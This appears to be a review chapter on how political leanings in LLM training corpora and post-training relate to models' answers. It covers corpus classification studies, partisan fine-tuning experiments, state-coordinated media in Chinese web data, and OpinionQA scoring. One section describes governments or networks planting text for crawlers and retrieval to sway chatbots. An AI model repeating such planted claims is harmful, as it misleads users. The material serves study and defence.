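Ceron and colleagues made the most thorough measurement so far. They studied OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three open models with published training data. The models were trained on different datasets, mostly in English. Classifying every document was impractical, so the team used reservoir sampling to draw random samples. This method keeps the first $N$ documents the program reads, then adds the $i$-th document with probability $N/i$, replacing a random document already in the sample. Every document therefore has the same chance of being in the final sample. The team set $N$ at 500,000 for OLMo's main corpus and 200,000 for most of the others, left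 out the collections of code and mathematics, and removed non-English text.

Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labeled each document left, right or neutral. If one model labeled a document neutral and the other labeled it left or right, the left or right label was used. If one labeled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used. The neutral label covered both centrist texts and texts with no political content.

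| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining, OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
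| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Roughly 95% of the pretraining documents were politically neutral. Across all the datasets, neutral text included arithmetic problems, cancer research and reports of football seasons. The left-leaning and right-leaning documents shared many subjects, such as the federal government and China. Minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing were more typical of left-leaning documents, while taxation, Christianity and gun laws were more typical of right-leaning ones.

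The two classifiers made many mistakes. Together they found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a set of 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. On 145 documents from one of the corpora, they found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. But when they assigned a side, they were usually right. Given these errors, the true ratios may be higher than the table shows. Correcting Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 would raise it to about 2.3 using the error rates from the news articles, or about 2.2 using those from the corpus documents.

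That correction is only a rough guide, because the test articles were much more political than the corpus. The pair labeled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. The rate must have been lower in Dolma 3, where the pair labeled only 6% of all documents that way. But even a rate of 1 or 2% would mean that roughly a sixth to a third of the "political" documents were neutral, and nobody knows how those mistakes would divide between left and right.

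The classifiers' instructions may also have affected the count. They listed American partisan phrases ("death tax" for the right, "corporate welfare" for the left) and described support for regulation as a left-leaning position. An article that uses climate research to argue for emission limits could therefore count as left-leaning. A corpus with many such articles is one-sided if the standard is equal treatment, but it might not be if the standard is expert evidence.

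As a check, the team matched web addresses with 94 heavily visited American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied about 85% of the matched documents in Dolma 3 and 86% in RefinedWeb. The check supports the direction of the lean much better than its size. Of the 94 outlets, 74 (79%) were left-leaning to begin with, and an outlet counted as left-leaning if it had more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, however many neutral ones it published. The paper also gives two descriptions of the method, one of which uses the classifiers to select the documents, so the check may not be fully independent of them.

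Some choices by developers seem to change the size of the political lean a good deal. According to the paper's appendix, the pretraining corpus for OLMo 2, the previous generation of the same model, had about 2.8 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 for OLMo 3. The ratio in the example answers was nearly 12 for OLMo 2 and about 6 for OLMo 3. If the team used the same classifiers for both generations, the lean shrank by a third or more but was still to the left.

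The high ratios in post-training data are based on only 3,289 left-leaning example answers and 523 right-leaning ones. Some common topics in that data have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect". Many of the left-leaning answers may show an assistant refusing a prejudiced request or recommending tolerance. Developers could have included them for safety reasons, without intending to influence what the model says about taxes, but they may still influence it.

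### From documents to model answers

A ratio of left to right is too crude to compare with what a model says about a particular policy. The team therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. For each policy they calculated a stance score:

$$\text{stance} = \frac{\text{support} - \text{oppose}}{\text{support} + \text{oppose}}$$

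The score is 1 if every document that takes a side supports the policy, −1 if they all oppose it, and 0 if they are evenly split. These are the results for RefinedWeb, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
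| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The score leaves out neutral documents and doesn't depend on how many documents there are. Ten documents split eight to two get the same score as a thousand split 800 to 200, although the thousand would presumably have far more effect in training. Some policies are also hard to judge. Two people who labelled 200 documents agreed closely on environmental protection (0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on financial policy (0.48). On the same documents, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 78% precision and 84% recall.

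To measure the models' stances for the comparison, the team used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement is a proposal for free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. A model's answer can change with the wording, so the team wrote six versions of each statement, including a negated one, and paired each version with twelve sets of instructions. They asked for 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement. Consistent agreement or disagreement moved the model's stance on the relevant policy towards 1 or −1.

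The two sets of scores were similar. The correlation between OLMo 3's answers and its training data ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across training stages. For Falcon2 it was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, mainly because it gave so many unusable answers. The average over all seven comparisons was 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already had a correlation above 0.9, so its answers leaned the same way as the text before post-training.

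### How much the correlation shows

The average of 0.88 is high partly because five of the seven comparisons involve versions of OLMo 3. Giving each of the three model families equal weight lowers it to about 0.82. Every comparison also uses the same eight policies, so the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Falcon2, for example, runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

A high correlation is also easy to get with only eight broad policies. In RefinedWeb, the four policies with positive scores are usually associated with the left, and the four with negative scores are associated with the right. A model that fully supported the first four and fully opposed the others would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores, slightly higher than Falcon2's actual result. The correlation therefore shows that Falcon2 and the text lean the same way, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned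 how much more support one left-leaning policy has in the text than another.

A match between a model's answers and its training data also doesn't show that the model reflects its own corpus in particular. The pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so Falcon2's answers would probably match OLMo's training data nearly as well as its own. The team chose different datasets to rule out shared data as an explanation, but all of these corpora draw heavily on the same web. A stricter test would use policies on which the corpora disagree and check whether each model's answers match its own corpus more closely than the others. Two candidates from the paper are open foreign policy and liberal economic policy, where RefinedWeb and the Pile differ significantly from OLMo's corpora.

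Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes cause. Reverse causation is a minor concern for the base models, since most of the text predates them. A shared error is more worrying. GPT-5.4 mini, which labelled the documents, was also trained on web text, and if it tends to label ambiguous passages as progressive, the corpora would look more like the models' answers than they are. Experiments that change the training text avoid this problem. A later section describes them, along with research on state-coordinated media in corpora.

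Finally, the study includes no poll of public opinion, so it can't show how well the training data represent the public. In RefinedWeb, 79% of the documents that take a side on environmental protection support it. If 79% of the public does too, the corpus represents the public well on that issue despite the unequal split, but if only 55% does, the corpus is badly skewed. The left-to-right ratios have the same limitation. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their data contain, and do not recommend making the two sides equal.

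### Training data compared with a survey

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used survey data on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, guns and voting rights. Political scientists had previously asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. For example, 53.6% of respondents, including 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats, agreed with the Court that states could not prohibit religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic.

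Xu and colleagues searched five corpora for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B rated every document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5, and the researchers turned the average into a probability. They then asked eight models the survey questions, in six forms with five answers each. This gave them three measures of support for each ruling: among the public, in the documents and in each model's answers.

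Two versions of an earlier OLMo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus their developers had used. Most of the eight models had no significant correlation with the survey respondents. Because differences between correlations can arise by chance, the researchers applied the Williams test, which is designed to compare two correlations that both involve the same model's answers. GPT-4o and the two OLMo models correlated significantly more strongly with three of the corpora than with the surveyed groups. For Llama 3 70B, the test found no significant difference between its correlation with its training data (0.53) and with Democrats (0.48).

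The correlations are lower than those Ceron and colleagues found, but the test is harder. A model can't do well across 32 rulings just by favouring the left on everything, because some cases divide the parties much less than others. With 32 cases, the 95% interval around 0.63 runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.80, so some link is very likely. But a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the model's answers from case to case. Post-training, the wording of the questions and errors in the ratings could all contribute to the rest.

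OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, but the model still matched corpora that other organisations had built, which again suggests that much of the web leans in similar ways. Of the five corpora, C4 and the Pile resembled the other three less, possibly because their builders had filtered them differently. But on the eight broad policies in the other study, the Pile and RefinedWeb had a correlation of 0.997. Differences between corpora may therefore be easier to find on specific questions, which are also the ones officials usually ask.

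The political views of BLOOMZ, a model trained on many languages, did not correlate significantly with those in the corpora. Xu and colleagues suspect that text in other languages contains a different mix of political views. If so, measurements of English corpora may not describe what a multilingual model has learned. This matters for policy advice because most officials in the world do not work in English.

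Some of the ratings look doubtful. In the two cases about access to Donald Trump's financial records, documents from Dolma averaged about 1.5 out of 5, indicating strong opposition to the rulings. About 61% of survey respondents and 85% of Democrats agreed with those rulings. Such strong opposition online would be surprising, so the search may have found the wrong documents, or Llama may have misjudged what counted as support. The rank correlation between Llama's ratings and people's ratings of the same sample was 0.68, so mistakes of this kind are possible. Errors in a few cases would probably weaken a real link more often than they would create a false one.

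The two studies seem to disagree about post-training. Ceron and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between OLMo 3 and its example answers, while Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation for the earlier OLMo. But the earlier model's example answers included relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and its preference data for only 10, which is too little to rule out an effect. General examples about tolerance or fairness could also affect a model's answers about a court case that never appears in the data, and a keyword search would miss those examples.

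### Social and economic issues in C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* (Jaebeom You and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 politically sensitive topics in C4. The researchers had a language model judge the text from the viewpoints of several personas, so the result depends less on a single reading. They also used equivalence tests, which check whether a political lean is small enough to ignore. These give a claim of balance much firmer support than an ordinary significance test, which can fail to find a lean simply because the sample is small.

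C4 leaned clearly to the left on social and cultural topics, including gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic topics. The study also found evidence that such leanings can carry over into models' answers. Some of this evidence came from training models further on the text.

The economic result from C4 is hard to reconcile with RefinedWeb, where 74% of the documents that took a side opposed liberal economic policy. The corpora may differ because C4's builders used stricter word filters, but the definitions may matter more. Ceron and colleagues put free markets, deregulation, privatisation and competition into one category, so a complaint about a privatised water company could count as opposition to all of them. Settling the question would require labelling both corpora in the same way. If the C4 result holds more widely, a single left-to-right ratio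 would exaggerate the skew behind a model's advice on taxes and understate it on abortion.

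## Experiments that change the training text

Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation between training text and models' answers, but the correlation can't show that the text caused the answers. To show that, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same.

For the invented policy, researchers could train two identical copies of an untrained model on different posts. One copy would learn from the original 260 posts, of which 77% support the policy, and the other from 260 posts that match the population's true split, with 104 in support and 156 opposed. If both copies then went through the same post-training and answered the same questions, any consistent difference in their answers would have to come from the posts.

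Training large models from scratch is very expensive, so researchers usually take an existing model and train it a little more on a certain kind of text. The result shows what that text can do to the model, but not how much of a commercial chatbot's stance came from similar text, because the chatbot's developer mixed such text with an enormous amount of other material and then added post-training.

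### Further training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early experiment of this kind on two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They collected six sets of text of similar size, three from news sources (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three from Reddit forums (left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political). They chose established sources to test the effect of respectable text, and removed probable hate speech to avoid creating hateful models. They trained a copy of each model on each set, then tested the copies with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that scores people from −10 to 10 on social and economic scales.

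Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Text from left-leaning Reddit forums took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (fairly conservative) to −3.03 (fairly liberal), but most of the other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social scores by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news, while news had the larger effect on economic scores. Text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 usually moved the models further from the centre than earlier text did. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push them to the extremes.

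The shifts may be small because a model's original pretraining is hard to undo, or just because the researchers added too little text. The questionnaire is also a crude measure, because RoBERTa can't write an answer. Instead, the researchers had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

The later part of the experiment is more relevant to government work. The team trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and false political claims, all on the same labelled examples. On false claims, the original model scored 88.8%, the version trained on left-leaning news 88.6% and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit forums 86.0%. These averages don't show that the versions made different kinds of mistakes. The left-trained versions were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets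 and more lenient with those from left-leaning ones, and the right-trained versions did the opposite. For example, both left-trained versions accepted a misleading claim by Senator Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan, and both right-trained versions rejected it. The results were reversed for a claim by Trump about rising crime.

A ministry that checked only the average accuracy of its comment-sorting software would miss a problem like this. Combining the partisan versions raised the score on false claims somewhat, to 90.9%, but that requires running several models and deciding what to do when they disagree.

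In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models and a more realistic test. Simulated users argued with a model for five turns in each of nearly 150,000 conversations. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For instance, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user because it gives the state too much power.

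The researchers then trained copies of a model on political articles about the same 52,304 subjects from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. Depending on the text, this kind of training could largely erase the preference for left-leaning users or reverse it. A developer's choice of reference works can therefore change whose arguments a model accepts. The encyclopedias differ in style as well as politics, so the experiment can't show which feature of the articles was responsible.

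### Post-training as a rival cause

Post-training can also create a slant, and researchers disagree about which stage matters more. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, attribute models' favouritism towards particular countries to post-training. They compared the base and chat versions of seven models from seven companies in the United States, France and China. They gave the models short accounts of invented incidents, such as a country shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and made them choose which country had acted more justifiably.

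The researchers swapped the countries' roles and also asked which country had acted less justifiably, to distinguish favouritism from a habit of picking the first option. Many scenarios failed this check, and the main analysis used only 31 of the 79.

Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China, which isn't significantly different from zero. The chat version scored 2.91. These scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model picks China:

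$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}$$

A score of 2.91 therefore means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it.

However, only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Two of the other Chinese models finished close to neutral, and Yi, from 01.AI, moved slightly against China. The direction of the shift matched the company's home region in six of seven cases, which could easily be luck (p = 0.125). A test that also accounted for the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032), but Qwen's shift was by far the largest.

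The Qwen result is still hard to explain by pretraining alone, since Bladon and Bent describe Qwen's pretraining data as mainly Chinese. The base model may have learned a preference that the test didn't reveal. A base model continues a document, and a document about an invented incident could come from a writer on either side. Post-training turns the model into a single assistant with a more consistent point of view, which might bring out associations it already had. Bladon and Bent accept they can't rule this out. The paper's title also goes further than its evidence, because the researchers didn't examine what happened during post-training. The annotators' opinions, a company's rules or example answers written by another model could each have caused the shift.

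Other research points towards pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the post-training examples between models with different pretraining. After the swap, models with the same pretraining still resembled each other more than models with the same post-training examples did. This is better evidence about cause than a before-and-after comparison, because the researchers controlled what changed. But they measured cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement), and political opinions may behave differently. Ceron and colleagues did study political opinions, and found that OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as its corpus before post-training.

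The effect of post-training may depend on the question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), post-training had a small or moderate effect on the answers to most of the political questions tested, but it reversed the direction of the lean in several cases. For example, the lean of two sizes of Llama 3.1 reversed on stay-at-home parenting. The paper also shows why base models are hard to test. When asked the questions directly, the Llama and OLMo base models didn't give yes-or-no answers that the researchers could score.

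These results probably mean that pretraining supplies most of a model's political associations, while post-training affects which of them the assistant expresses and how strongly. If so, rebalancing the corpus would not prevent a company from adding a slant later, and a careful company could use post-training to hide a slant learned from the corpus without removing it.

### Training for truthfulness

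A company can also change a model's political stance by accident. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during post-training. They gave three publicly available reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

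The preferences of the people who judged the training answers could explain that result. To test this, the team trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions that often lead models to false answers, and simple facts written by other language models. About 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others was political, and the team removed the political material it found. It trained three sizes of the Pythia model on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the new reward models still scored the left-leaning statements higher, usually by a wider margin in the larger models.

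Differences in accuracy might partly explain the preference for left-leaning statements on climate change, where one side's statements may conflict with the scientific evidence. But accuracy seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the preference was strongest on labour unions, where many disagreements are about values, and the models trained on facts favoured right-leaning statements on the death penalty and taxation. Pythia may also have learned during pretraining to associate left-leaning language with documents that contain reliable facts.

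The researchers tested whether simple word patterns could explain the lean, for example if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often. They trained a crude model that used only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models but not on the other three datasets, so style probably explains the lean only in the first case. The cause of the lean remains unknown. GPT-3.5 also wrote the political statements used for testing, and its left-leaning statements may have sounded more like facts.

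Two of the yardsticks from the first section can therefore conflict during training. Training a model to respect expert evidence may make it treat the two sides less equally, even on questions that the evidence doesn't settle.

### Transfer between languages

Most of these experiments used English text, but many officials use other languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) first tested 15 models on 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models were consistent enough to analyse. Their answers were very similar in all five languages, although polls show that opinions differ considerably between European countries. One exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

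Similar answers could still be a coincidence, so the researchers changed the models' opinions in one language and checked whether their opinions in the others changed too. They trained the models on statements from English-language party manifestos using direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training that shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely. For a right-leaning model, the preferred answers agreed with right-leaning statements and disagreed with left-leaning ones. The researchers made left-leaning and right-leaning versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5, using 20,000 examples for each version.

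The models' opinions moved by similar amounts in all five languages, even though every training example was in English. Right-leaning training had the larger effect because the models had started on the left. The effect looked weaker in written summaries of policy issues, where most of the models given right-leaning training still leaned left. Such summaries are closer to what an official would ask for, so the questionnaire results may exaggerate how much the training would change real advice.

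A German official who asks a question in German may therefore receive opinions that the model learned from English. The researchers caution that this may not hold for languages such as Chinese or Arabic, which they didn't test. Bladon and Bent found some signs of a language effect even between English and French. The chat version of Mistral, a French model, disfavoured France in English and slightly favoured it in French. But it assigned only about 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers in English, versus 60% in French, so the two results are hard to compare.

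### From state media to a chatbot's answer

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced text from a government to commercial chatbots in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They argue that governments influence models they neither own nor regulate by controlling the media from which the models learn. They focus on state-coordinated media, news that a government has scripted or selected, whether or not the publisher labels it as such. Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT without such news and compare the two versions, so the researchers rely on six studies that each cover part of the path from government to chatbot.

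The researchers first examined training text from the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus, which has nearly 190 million web pages. They compared these pages with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles to make copying likely. More than 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

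Most of the 1.64% of pages that matched contained only some passages of official wording, not whole propaganda articles. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. Blocking official websites would therefore remove only a small part of this text. For comparison, the same search for text from Chinese Wikipedia found matches in 0.13% of the pages, about a twelfth as many.

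Next they looked for evidence that commercial models had learned from the same material. They took 1,000 distinctive twenty-word phrases from state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Versions of GPT and Claude did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the corpus. One was a slogan about upholding Xi Jinping's ideas that continues with numbered lists of political duties. The team chose phrases that a model was likely to memorise, so these rates are a poor guide to how much of the material a model remembers overall.

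The third study was an experiment on Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. The researchers trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages of similar length, without the pages that matched state-coordinated media

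All the copies then received the same English post-training and answered 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a copy that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the extra text had no effect, answers from a copy trained on it would be chosen about 50% of the time. After training on 6,400 examples from scripted articles, a copy's answers were chosen almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

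A win rate measures how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much. Some of the differences were large. The team asked the copies in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original copy and the one trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it was, but the copy trained on scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country". The team also found an increase when GPT-4o rated each answer separately, and reproduced the main result with Llama 3.1.

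The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with it. It was weaker in English and other languages. This differs from Weeber and colleagues' result, in which training in English had about the same effect in all five Western languages. Those languages have more in common with one another than with Chinese, and the experiments also used different training methods.

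If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media in a similar way, they should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, then asked nine research assistants which answer was more positive. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time when the topic was China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was not. The researchers also used a language model as the judge. On questions about China, it chose the Chinese-language answer 84.0% of the time when GPT-4o had written the answers and 88.2% when Claude Opus had. Both figures were higher than those for smaller models from the same companies.

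The fifth study used questions from real people, including 822 messages Chinese-speaking users had sent to a chatbot, and found the same pattern. In a sample of conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half the users asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. A slant in that writing could reach readers who don't know a chatbot produced it.

Finally, the team compared 37 countries, including Romania, Denmark and Japan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Four models answered roughly 134 questions about each country's government, leaders and institutions, both in English and in the national language. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In the countries with the most press freedom, there was little difference,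 or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical.

### Other explanations for the state media results

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, some of them harmless. For example, people writing in Chinese may be more positive about China for reasons unrelated to the state. Their argument depends on whether the other studies and checks make these explanations less likely.

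| Other explanation | Evidence against it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Official slogans are easy to guess | 44% of the ordinary phrases had only one ending in the corpus, compared with about 6% of the official ones | The count treated small variations as different endings |
| Chinese writing is generally favourable to China | Scripted articles changed Llama 2 more than ordinary Chinese web pages did | The ordinary pages also had an effect |
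| Any political news would have the same effect | Scripted articles changed Llama 2 more than other articles on similar topics | The topic categories were broad |
| Models are more positive about everything in Chinese | The assistants saw no clear difference on questions about other countries | Several models also favoured Russia and North Korea more in Chinese |
| The researchers' questions were unrealistic | Real users' questions gave the same result | All of these questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party |
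| The pattern exists only in China | Answers about 37 other countries varied with press freedom | Countries with a free press also differ in other ways |

The general tone of Chinese writing is the most serious of these alternative explanations. The experiment on Llama 2 suggests that tone explains part of the effect, since ordinary web pages moved the model in the same direction. But many of those pages come from an internet where the government removes criticism, so comparing them with scripted articles may understate the total effect of state control.

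Comparing countries can't establish cause. A government that controls the press may also govern a poorer country with fewer writers online, and either difference could affect a model's answers. To check whether models were simply more positive in certain languages, the team asked about the United States and China instead, and the pattern disappeared. The original pattern also held for most of the models when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the language of comparison.

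The experiment shows that a modest amount of scripted news can change a small model, but the conditions favoured a large effect. The articles came at the end of Llama 2's training, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The scripted articles also had less effect on answers in Chinese when the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese. A company that invests in post-training in many languages might therefore reduce the influence of state media considerably.

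Companies can also make the slant stronger. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. China regulates DeepSeek's developer directly, and Chinese text seems to have a small influence on an American model by comparison.

The commercial models in the main studies are now old. Waight and colleagues used the newest models available when their paper came out to repeat the tests of memorised phrases, the comparison of Chinese and English answers and the 37-country study. Their project website links to those results, but its overview gives figures only for the original models. The percentages above are therefore not measurements of today's chatbots.

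The researchers believe the influence they found has so far been mostly unintentional. Governments wrote the news for human readers, and crawlers collected it because it was free and plentiful. State outlets rarely need subscription income, while many independent newspapers use paywalls or block crawlers. The same process can spread useful information. In a smaller study of national vaccination schedules, the team found signs that public health agencies influence models' answers too.

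### Text planted on purpose

Governments and parties that know about this influence have a reason to write text for web crawlers to collect. Graf and colleagues found that content posted in public discussion areas can end up in training data.

Researchers disagree about whether pro-Russian networks have already changed models in this way. These networks republish the same claims in bulk across many websites, and chatbots have sometimes repeated them. Some researchers think the models learned the claims in training. Others think the chatbots found them through retrieval, usually on obscure subjects that no reliable outlet had covered. In that case, the networks would have filled a gap in the search results without changing the models.

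A chatbot's answer can look the same whether the claim came from its training text or from a search, but switching off search would help to separate the two. If the claim disappears, retrieval was probably responsible. If it remains, researchers could put the question to an older model whose training ended before the network published the claim. If that model gives the same answer, it must have learned it elsewhere, perhaps from the state broadcaster that the network was copying.

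Claims that a chatbot finds through search are easier to correct than claims it learned in training. A company can block a website from its search results in a day, and a careful user can check the pages the chatbot cites. A claim learned in training comes with no citation, and removing it may require further training. But a network can also fill a gap in search results with much less effort than it needs to change a model. Its pages have to compete with everything else in the corpus to influence training, but one page may be enough to influence search results on a question that nobody else has written about.

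## Comparing a model's answers with opinion polls

Outsiders can ask a commercial chatbot the questions that pollsters ask people, even though they usually can't retrain it or inspect its training corpus. OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known test of this kind. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. Pew also records respondents' characteristics, such as age, income, religion and politics. The researchers could therefore work out how the American public answered each question, and how each of 60 groups answered it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

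### Turning answers into a score

Santurkar and colleagues gave a model one question at a time, with the options labelled A, B, C and so on. They read off the probability it assigned to each letter as the next piece of text, instead of having it write a reply. In one example, the question was how much the ease of getting guns legally contributes to gun violence. The natural logarithms of the model's probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". These convert to probabilities of 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers very close to zero. After dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1, the model's answer was about 55% "a great deal" and 45% "a fair amount". The researchers analysed refusals to answer separately.

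The next step is to compare the model's split with people's. The options have an order, and the comparison should respect it. If everybody answered "a great deal", a model that always picked "a fair amount" would be closer than one that always picked "not at all". The Wasserstein distance takes account of this. It is the least movement needed to turn one spread of answers into the other, where moving all the answers by one option costs 1. The representativeness score for a set of questions $Q$ is

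$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Here $W_q$ is the Wasserstein distance on question $q$, and $N_q is the number of answer options, excluding refusal. Identical distributions of answers score 1. If all the people chose one end of the scale and the model chose the other, the score would be 0.

Suppose a question has four ordered options. The distance is then the sum of the gaps between the two running totals.

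| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Model | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Public, running total | 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 0% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Gap | 10 | 30 | 50 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 90 percentage points, or 0.9, so the score is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.70.

A score of 0.70 is worse than it sounds, because a model that gave every option 25% would score 0.90 on this question without reflecting anybody's opinion. The score also doesn't show the direction of an error. A model that split its answers 40/40/20/0 would also score 0.70, although it leans towards the opposite end of the scale.

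### Results for early models

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 groups resembled the general public more closely than any model did. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

The base models came closest to moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans (see the first section), but the scores for two of them don't support the conclusion that post-training brought the models nearer to liberals.

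| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

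The post-trained model matched all of these groups less well, but its closest match was with liberals.

The main reason seems to be that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while members of real groups disagree with one another. To check this, the researchers altered each group's answers so that the most common one dominated. On contentious questions, the model's answers matched the exaggerated answers of liberals and moderates much better than their real ones. A researcher who looked only at the most common answers would have called the model highly representative of Democrats.

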